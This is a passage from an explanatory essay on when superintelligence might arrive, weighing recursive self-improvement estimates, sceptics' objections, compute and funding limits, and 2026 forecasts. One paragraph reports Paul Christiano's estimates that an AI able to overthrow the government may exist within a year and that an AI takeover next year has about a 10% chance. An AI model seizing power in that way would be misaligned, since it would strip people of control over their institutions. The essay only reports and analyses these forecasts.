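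Ramez Naam, who also argued that charts of AI progress exaggerate what AI can do in real work, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith lists some of the reasons: AI still automates only short pieces of research, each gain in ability should speed up research less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. In a second essay, Naam argues that large teams of agents are less effective than many people believe, which would mean millions of copies add less than the simple model assumes.

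The table below uses Cunningham and colleagues' method to show how the loop's strength depends on *r* and on how much AI has raised total research effort over those 16 points.

| AI's effect on research effort | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 2 times | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4 times | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 10 times | 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.87 |

If *r* is 1, Naam's estimate is equivalent to AI having multiplied research effort by 1.3 to 1.6, which is close to the gain in value that technical workers reported in METR's survey. Someone who accepts the fourfold figure and an *r* of 2 would conclude that the loop has already passed the threshold. All of these figures are within the range of published estimates.

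The table also gives averages over a period in which AI was changing fast. They include early 2025, when coding agents were new and not very good, so they can't show how high the gain per point is now. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight of the 16 points, the gain per point in that stretch was about 17%, which is above the threshold even with *r* at 1.

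METR's measurement that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled doesn't settle the question, because a feedback loop can speed up progress a lot without running away. If the other research inputs keep growing at their old rate, feedback of strength *f* eventually multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − *f*). A loop of strength 0.5 therefore doubles the pace but doesn't increase it further. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, also points out that a system can pass the threshold for runaway progress before anyone sees an acceleration, just as an epidemic can be spreading while there are still few cases.

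Naam's estimate is hard to reconcile with METR's. A loop of strength 0.1 to 0.2 would eventually make algorithms improve only 11% to 25% faster than they would without feedback. Either AI caused much less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks, or most of the acceleration will fade as the easy discoveries run out, or Naam's figure is too low.

The optimists and sceptics also consider *p* at different times. Naam and Cunningham's team estimate it from a period when people still did much of the research, while Davidson and Patel ask what happens after AI takes over the research. As AI does more of the work, *p* should rise, and with full automation and plentiful experiments it could reach 1 or more. A weak loop today is therefore good evidence that an explosion hasn't started, but much weaker evidence that one won't start later. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham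 call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of their model, and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

AI companies could reduce this uncertainty fairly easily. In the most convincing test, a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and see which made more difference, but few companies would want to do this on their main projects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If managers said that doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, a company's millionth AI researcher would add very little.

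## What other reasons are there to doubt that it will come soon?

Many people doubt that superintelligence is close without considering the returns to AI research. Some think a change this large is too unusual to expect in any particular decade, and others think today's models lack something that more chips and data won't supply. Others doubt that the money will last, or question the motives of the people making the predictions.

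### Extraordinary changes are rare

Williams begins the case for scepticism with priors, meaning what we should expect before looking at the specific evidence. Believers in imminent superintelligence predict that the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen in the next few years. Changes like that almost never happen, so anyone who predicts one needs unusually strong evidence.

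Technologists also have a history of promising things too early. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many others thought natural spoken dialogue with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so every year for decades. Bill Gates publicly predicted at different times that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015. These expectations were eventually met, but it took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. A sceptic who said every year that natural spoken dialogue wouldn't come within three years would have been right for a very long time, but wrong in the last few years before it arrived, when the forecast mattered.

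How much evidence we need before expecting superintelligence soon depends on the starting probability, which depends on what we compare superintelligence with. There have been perhaps two comparable transformations in the last 12,000 years, farming and industry. At that rate, the chance of another in any five years is about one in 1,200. But for nearly all of that time, nobody was trying to build a thinking machine. We could instead count from 1956, when AI research began as a field, and treat each year as one failed attempt. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that something will happen in the next *m* attempts after *n* failures. After 70 failed years, the chance for the next five is 5/76, or 6.6%.

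If the AI results of 2026 were ten times as likely with superintelligence less than five years away as they would be otherwise, then seeing them multiplies the odds that it is that close by ten.

| Starting point | Chance before the evidence | If the evidence multiplies the odds by 10 | If it multiplies them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two great transformations in 12,000 years | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
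| Seventy years of AI research without success | 6.6% | 41% | 88% |

The second starting point treats 1957 and 2026 alike, even though far more people and money go into AI now. Nobody can measure the multiplier, because an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis even if machines stay superhuman only at work a computer can check.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the burden of proof has moved. It used to be reasonable to assume that AI couldn't do a task until someone showed that it could. After so many successes, theahura thinks we should assume the opposite, and has yet to hear an explanation of why AI can't do any given thing a person can. This is a good reply to someone who thinks AI will never match people, but a weak one to someone who thinks it won't by 2030. The argument from priors is also much stronger against a sudden transformation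 of the economy, which has no precedent, than against a machine that outperforms people, since machines already do that in many narrower fields.

### AI as Normal Technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave the best-known alternative to the superintelligence forecasts its name. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared AI in scale to the industrial revolution and said that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics.

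Much of their case concerns how slowly people adopt inventions, which matters more for abundance than for superintelligence. They also distinguish ability from power, a distinction reflected in the title of an October interview with Narayanan, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Changing the world takes money, legal authority and other people's cooperation as well as intelligence, so a brilliant adviser with no budget may change nothing. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would quickly run the world, but not a reason to expect one later, because forecasters define superintelligence by what it can do, and a system with no authority would still count.

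Slow feedback is a more direct obstacle. A model practising on programming problems that take ten minutes to run and mark can go through more than 50,000 rounds in a year. If it has to wait three months to learn whether a business decision worked, it can go through only four. Running 10,000 copies would produce 40,000 results in that year, but the model could still learn from them only four times. An AI might therefore become superhuman at programming long before it does at running a company.

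The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes the claim that AI progress has strict "speed limits". One reason to agree is that human managers also get only a few rounds of feedback on big decisions, yet some become very good at making them. They draw on reading, other people's experience and general good sense. So the limit applies only if AI continues to need far more practice than people do. Models may also learn a lot from records of people's past decisions, though such records rarely show what would have happened otherwise.

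In the July keynote, Narayanan said the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it". Because the framework assumes there won't be a discontinuity, it can't count as evidence against one. Someone who expects runaway progress in 2028 could accept the whole framework for 2027.

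After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, many readers moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the two told these readers that the shift was strange. If one product can change someone's mind about the path of AI, they wrote, the evidence behind the earlier opinion can't have been very good. The same applies to anyone whom a single proof converted in November 2026. But enough results together should still change someone's mind, and the trends METR and Epoch AI measure draw on many models over several years.

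### Are today's models missing something?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks large language models are useful but will never lead to real intelligence. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta to build an alternative and raised a reported $1 billion for it. His company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which predict how the physical world will change in response to an action.

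LeCun's main evidence is how badly machines handle things that people find easy. In October he said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with household tasks a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). He also said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, according to *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

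LeCun blames the training method. A language model learns largely by predicting the next word, which works because the vocabulary is finite and the model can give every word a probability. Nobody can list everything that a camera might show next. When someone knocks a glass off a table, a model can usefully predict that the glass will fall and probably break, but not where every splinter will land. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, turns its input into a compact description and predicts the next description, leaving out unpredictable details.

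He also argues that a four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT. A child that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes deliver two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes, roughly as much data as 30 trillion word fragments of text. But bytes are a poor measure of learning, because most of what a child sees is almost identical to what it saw a moment earlier, and children born blind also learn how the world works.

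Some of LeCun's earlier claims have not held up. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots got this right little more than a year later. In 2023 he argued that errors must accumulate as a model writes, so a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. But models now go back and fix their mistakes. Otherwise, even one error in a million words would have invalidated a proof as long as Claude's of the Riemann hypothesis.

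LeCun's present position allows for such results. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is very large, since AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software. LeCun could be right about robots and still be wrong about automated researchers, which might then look for the missing ingredient themselves. His objection is stronger against the full definition of superintelligence, because designing a bridge or a laboratory experiment is cognitive work, and doing it better than the best engineers may well require a good grasp of physical cause and effect.

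The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bases his doubts on the unreliability of current models. In November he wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that models still follow instructions poorly and may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are spending. In December he told a technology summit in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026). Many people who expect AGI by 2030 would agree that it will not arrive in 2027.

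Unreliability does less harm when someone can check the work. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. With five tries, there is a 99% chance that at least one answer is right, and a checker can pick it out. Without a checker, the majority answer is right only 68% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it every time. So Marcus's objection applies mostly to open-ended work, where the models were already weakest.

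In March 2022, Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. But time horizons still grew about 200-fold between GPT-4, released a year later, and the best model of February 2026. Marcus has a partial defence, because he has long argued that neural networks need to work together with symbolic programs that follow explicit rules, and the proof checker behind the Riemann result is such a program.

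Another possible gap is that models don't learn on the job. Training sets a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. An accountant who learns in March that a client always pays late still knows it in June. A model can use that fact only if it is in the text the model reads for the task, either because someone included it or because the model saved a note earlier and retrieved it. Notes work well for facts like this one but less well for skills such as negotiating, which nobody gets good at by reading a predecessor's notes.

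This was Patel's old objection. The usual reply is that models can learn between versions. If 10,000 copies work around the clock for a month and the company trains the next model on what they did, that model starts with about 3,600 working years of experience. Training still has to pick out what is worth learning, which is again much easier where a computer can check the result. Clients may also refuse to let a company train on their records. The gap is real, but it probably matters less for AI research, where the company owns all the records.

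### Chips, money, power and data

Even if current methods are good enough, companies may not be able to keep scaling them up at the present pace. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some slowdown was inevitable, since the earlier boom started from a small base.

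Its effect on dates also depends on algorithms, because effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take. One column uses the estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The other uses twice that pace, the low end of Cotra's range for Anthropic.

| Growth in computing power per year | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 9-fold a year |
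|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 3.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 4.6 years | 2.7 years |
| None | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |

By this estimate, the slowdown so far adds a delay of about a year, and faster algorithms would more than make up for it. The bottom row is too optimistic, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, so algorithms would improve more slowly too. Chip sales are also only a rough guide to the size of the largest training runs, since a company can change the share of its machines it uses for training.

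Even 2.5-fold annual growth will be hard to sustain. Suppose each year's chips do 40% more computing per dollar and per watt. Buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year then takes 1.8 times as much money and electricity as the year before, or 18 times as much after five years. An industry that started at $500 billion a year would be spending $9 trillion a year, more than a quarter of what the United States now produces. A company that started with a one-gigawatt data centre would need eighteen of them, each drawing about as much power as a large nuclear reactor supplies.

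Spending on that scale is possible only if revenue from AI covers it. If it doesn't, growth in computing power has to slow sharply by the early 2030s, and the chance of reaching superintelligence in any one year should fall too. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect superintelligence either within about five years or much later.

Marcus doubts that the money will last even that long. His November essay cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. It also notes that in six months Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 54%. Nvidia finances many of the companies that buy its chips, and Marcus thought it might stop after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down. Huang's return ten days later, which NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), removes one of Marcus's reasons for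 doubt. Marcus has also warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, and he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

LeCun also expects a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). A crash would delay superintelligence, perhaps by years. But the chips that companies had already bought would still work, and researchers could keep improving the algorithms that run on them.

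Training data may also run short, because people have written a limited amount of text. In mathematics and programming, models can practise on problems that a computer sets and marks. For other work, theahura suggests that companies pay people to be recorded doing it. Recording 1,000 professionals for a year at $50 an hour would cost about $100 million, or 1% of the reported cost of the Claude 5.5 models. Such recordings could teach a model to match the people recorded, but they contain no examples of better work.

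### Do the companies talk this way to sell AI?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) calls the forecasts "politics masked as predictions" and notes that the people who warn loudest about superintelligence are the ones building it. He argues that they make themselves indispensable by presenting themselves as reluctant guardians against a catastrophe, a role that requires huge investment, light regulation and very few decision-makers. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball also blames the AI industry for imposing the story that AI could destroy humanity.

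It's not obvious that the story helps companies sell anything. LeCun, who thinks Anthropic's chief executive is "deluded", told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that the warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in a September post that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone it down in public. Marcus (2026) quotes the post in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. He accepts that some of the talk may be marketing but insists that the risks are real.

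If O'Sullivan is right about the motives, and a chief executive would predict imminent superintelligence whether or not it was coming, then the prediction is not evidence for or against its arrival. Sceptics have interests too, and LeCun has a billion dollars staked on the failure of language models. If we ignore what both sides say, we still have the machine-checked proofs and the tests that outsiders ran. Williams adds that many people with no stake in the companies share the forecast, and that the companies, unlike the fraudulent blood-testing firm Theranos, sell a technology that demonstrably works.

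Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is secret, and the company's motives matter more because outsiders can't check it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings. Readers have good reason to give the company's own estimates less weight than METR's, and to give METR's less weight than data anyone could inspect.

O'Sullivan also thinks talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. That could be true even if superintelligence arrives in 2028.

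### Doubting the direction or the speed

Nearly all of these reasons raise doubts about what Williams calls speed and scale, rather than direction. The argument from priors is about the next few years, and shortages of chips, money, power and data can only delay superintelligence. On its own, suspicion of the companies' motives supports neither kind of doubt.

Narayanan's disagreement is also about speed and scale. He ended his keynote with a vision of people and AI reaching "co-superintelligence" together. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which he imagined that human chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI systems. The post reasonably questions whether "normal" is the right word for that.

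LeCun and Marcus, who come closest to doubting that AI is heading toward superintelligence, doubt only that language models are the way to get there. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually in many fields, without a superhuman system suddenly appearing, and he is trying to build the kind of machine he thinks will work. Marcus accepts that some future AI may be better. If they are right, the delay could be much longer than any chip shortage would cause, because nobody can predict when someone will have the missing idea. That could take thirty years, as it did with speech, or a research group could already be testing the idea.

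## When do forecasters expect superintelligence?

Many of the forecasters who study automated AI research now expect superintelligence, or an AI just short of it, between 2027 and 2030. The median expert on one standing panel doesn't expect even AGI, a lower bar, until around 2050. Most of the 2027 to 2030 forecasts are a few weeks old. Several forecasters revised their dates in November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

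In the AI Futures Project's November update, Lifland and colleagues all now think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than half, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

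Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen, he gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If both figures cover roughly the same period and conditions, they imply about a 30% chance that a superintelligence with that power would use it.

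The heads of the leading AI companies have mostly given dates for AGI. By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within five years (Kokotajlo et al., *AI 2027*). Anthropic also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated that prediction in testable form and gave it around a 6% chance. Company leaders have an obvious interest in predicting early dates, but *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) finds that their recent forecasts only slightly overestimated the pace of progress.

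Few sceptics name a date. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, but still gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published in late November, the two agreed that the difference isn't huge and that either figure is high enough to need a serious plan.

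The newest survey dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and other experts, as well as superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

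| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Probably in 2027, without a slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown | November 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown | November 2026 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
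| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | November 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | November 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
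| LEAP experts | AGI | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | AGI | Within five years | By April 2025 |

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures for Anthropic that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

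| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
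| Full model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The same, also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

The first method compares an AI's research taste with that of human researchers. Suppose an AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026 and must improve by three standard deviations to become a SAR. If it gains 0.3 standard deviations a month, it gets there in July 2027, or in May 2028 at half that pace. This linear projection leaves out any further speedup from automation, so these dates may be too late. But taste is hard to measure, and a small error in the recent pace moves the date by months.

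The second method extrapolates a speedup exponentially. When Lifland and colleagues did this for coding in August, they first subtracted one from the speedup, because a speedup of one means AI doesn't help. For example, technical workers whom METR surveyed in the spring said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. The part above one grew from 0.3 to 1, so it doubled about every seven months. On that trend, the speedup reaches tenfold in January 2028 and fiftyfold in June 2029. Nobody knows what speedup corresponds to a SAR, and in this example assuming fiftyfold instead of tenfold delays the date by 17 months.

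People may also overstate how much AI helps them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests such claims by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. In Tadepalli's model, a sevenfold speedup is equivalent to having about 49 times the staff, because extra people get in one another's way. If AI gave Anthropic that speedup, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, but Tadepalli doubts its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of headcount to use current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same arithmetic, that is a speedup of only about 1.3 times. This excludes whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 1.3 and 7.

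In the index method, each extra point must recently have been adding more speedup than the one before, and the method projects that increase forward. If the staff's own reports are accurate, a SAR arrives in December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago and all of the speedup came since, it arrives in July.

The last two rows of the table use the group's full model, which simulates AI progress many times with different values for uncertain quantities. In Kokotajlo's August version, a speedup of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The group kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and half of those reach a SAR by February 2027. Adding the condition for May makes the date later, because the extra speed would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 between May and November, which is slower growth than in most of the simulations that reach 1.7.

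Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is roughly right, but it won't repair a wrong model, and a model that gave less than a 4% chance to what happened may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and came to no strong conclusion. In the typical remaining history, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's by September 2026. That fits Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview often chose better next steps than its researchers did, but fits badly with how poorly models did when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method.

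The result also depends on the figure of 1.7 for Anthropic's overall speedup, which METR puts between 1.3 and 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its contribution is between 1.24 and 2.6. A contribution of 1.24 would need little explanation, because it is within the range Ryan Greenblatt had already expected for this year.

Getting from a SAR to TED-AI takes a further assumption. If the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 is 70% and the chance of TED-AI is 50%, then TED-AI must also arrive by then in five out of seven cases where a SAR does. Tadepalli objects that METR's report contains no evidence about this step. People who expect superintelligence late often accept that AI research will be automated, but think an AI would still need data from other fields that nobody can collect quickly. Tadepalli finds this plausible but hasn't settled on it. I. J. Good's argument doesn't support the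 step either, because a machine that is excellent at designing AI may still lack the records it needs to become excellent at law. The 2027 date for a SAR therefore has much better support than the 35–65% for TED-AI.

### How the same authors' dates have moved

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors already thought events would probably go more slowly than in their scenario. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing it, and the other authors' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as one where progress is faster than in about 80% of possible outcomes.

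In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. According to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, some newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the most likely year from the old forecast with the medians from the new one.

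The dates then moved earlier again. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. *AI 2040*, a second scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes governments agreeing to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. In August, the group's forecasts moved only slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gave even odds of a SAR before 2029.

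Lifland has moved the most. In December 2025, his median for the automated coder was mid-2032, and a shift like Kokotajlo's would have brought it to about the start of 2031 by April. By November he thought a SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027, which implies a shift of more than three years in seven months.

The group's December 2025 dates were so late because it expected only small speedups before full automation. If AI has raised the pace to 1.7 times, as METR's evidence suggests, that assumption was wrong and a large revision makes sense. If METR's figure turns out to be too high, the group should undo most of the revision.

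### Why surveyed experts give later dates

The LEAP experts were answering a different question. The survey counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must be on sale, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as a human worker. A SAR that Anthropic kept to itself would not count, and neither would a TED-AI that cost ten times a lawyer's salary. (A footnote in the institute's own summary describes AGI as beating top human performance on most such tasks, which is a harder standard again.)

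The panel was also asked about AGI only indirectly. Experts first gave the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then forecast the year of that agreement, assuming it happens, and gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance passes one half only in the late 2050s. This is rough, since it combines medians from different people's answers, but the headline date of 2050 makes the panel look more confident than it is. AGI might also exist for a few years before most of the panel agrees that it does.

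Wording makes as much difference in other forecasts. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, the median dates for two descriptions of nearly the same event were 69 years apart. On Metaculus, a public platform that pools volunteers' forecasts, the main AGI question requires a system that can hold a long conversation, pass exams and assemble a complicated model car with a robot. In 2025, the median forecast was the early 2030s, but a SAR that had never moved a robot arm would not meet those requirements. Metaculus has a separate question about "weakly general" AI, which needs no robot but has to learn an old Atari game from limited play.

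Forecasts can also differ in what they assume about politics. The AI Futures Project and Christiano leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, while the LEAP question includes it. If an event has a 60% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, its overall chance is 45%. Christiano wants companies to pause their work on algorithms until their security and alignment are ready (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). If they do, nobody will be able to test his one-in-three forecast, because it assumes no deliberate slowdown.

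Even after these corrections, forecasters still disagree. In the same LEAP survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Both groups expected AGI about twenty years after that. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the same split between Lifland and Erdil, who disagree less about how fast test scores will rise than about what high scores mean. So AI can pass more software benchmarks without changing the experts' date for AGI much, because they expect the hard part to come afterwards.

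Forecasters' views have changed slowly. Over nine months, experts who answered twice raised their expectation of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 is comparable to farming. Superforecasters went from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts also disagree a lot, which the averages don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

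The experts gave their AGI dates between 20 April and 11 May 2026, months before METR began its investigation at Anthropic. Later survey waves have asked about other topics, such as risks in one and benefits in the next (described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*), so we don't know whether the panel would still say 2050. The experts' dates had changed little in the previous nine months, so I expect their dates would be earlier now but still well after 2030.

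### How many separate forecasts are there?

The early forecasts in the table are much less independent than they appear. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest influence on their new dates. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as another prominent reaction to the report. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) says he had already begun to shorten his timelines because of recent events, and shortened them further after hearing Christiano on Patel's podcast, partly because Christiano is so well respected.

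Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance of superintelligence by some date and hears from five forecasters. The chance rises to 96% if each forecaster has separate evidence that triples the odds, but only to 25% if all five rely on the same report, which triples the odds once. Christiano and the others fall somewhere in between, since they have their own arguments and interpret the report using different models. But most of them can't see the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

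The AI Futures Project's methods have the same weakness. The automation levels come from Anthropic, and the filter uses METR's estimate for Anthropic. The straight-line projection of research taste relies on the recent pace of progress, which METR also measured at Anthropic. Most of these methods give 2027, but that agreement rests partly on a shared assumption that one company's recent data are typical of what comes next.

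Mowshowitz thinks many people should have updated their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress and METR had largely confirmed it. On that view, the sudden rush of new dates reflects when people started paying attention more than what changed in November. He also thinks some people have now gone too far and treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

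Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people react so strongly to evidence of acceleration and so little to evidence against it, such as Google DeepMind's recent progress. Many had stopped counting Google DeepMind as a leading laboratory, but its Gemini 4 models have caught up with much of the competition. Its results on automating research, however, look closer to OpenAI's than to what METR described at Anthropic. If better internal AI already determined which company leads, a company with weaker internal models shouldn't have been able to catch up. Tadepalli admits that Google may still be behind on models it hasn't released. A review like METR's inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind would help to settle this, and we would learn more from it than from another ten forecasts that draw on the Anthropic review.

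## How have past forecasts fared?

Every predicted date for human-level or superhuman machines that has already passed was too early. But since about 2022, most forecasts of how well AI will do on tests have been too slow, in one case by 28 years.

### Sixty years of dates

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

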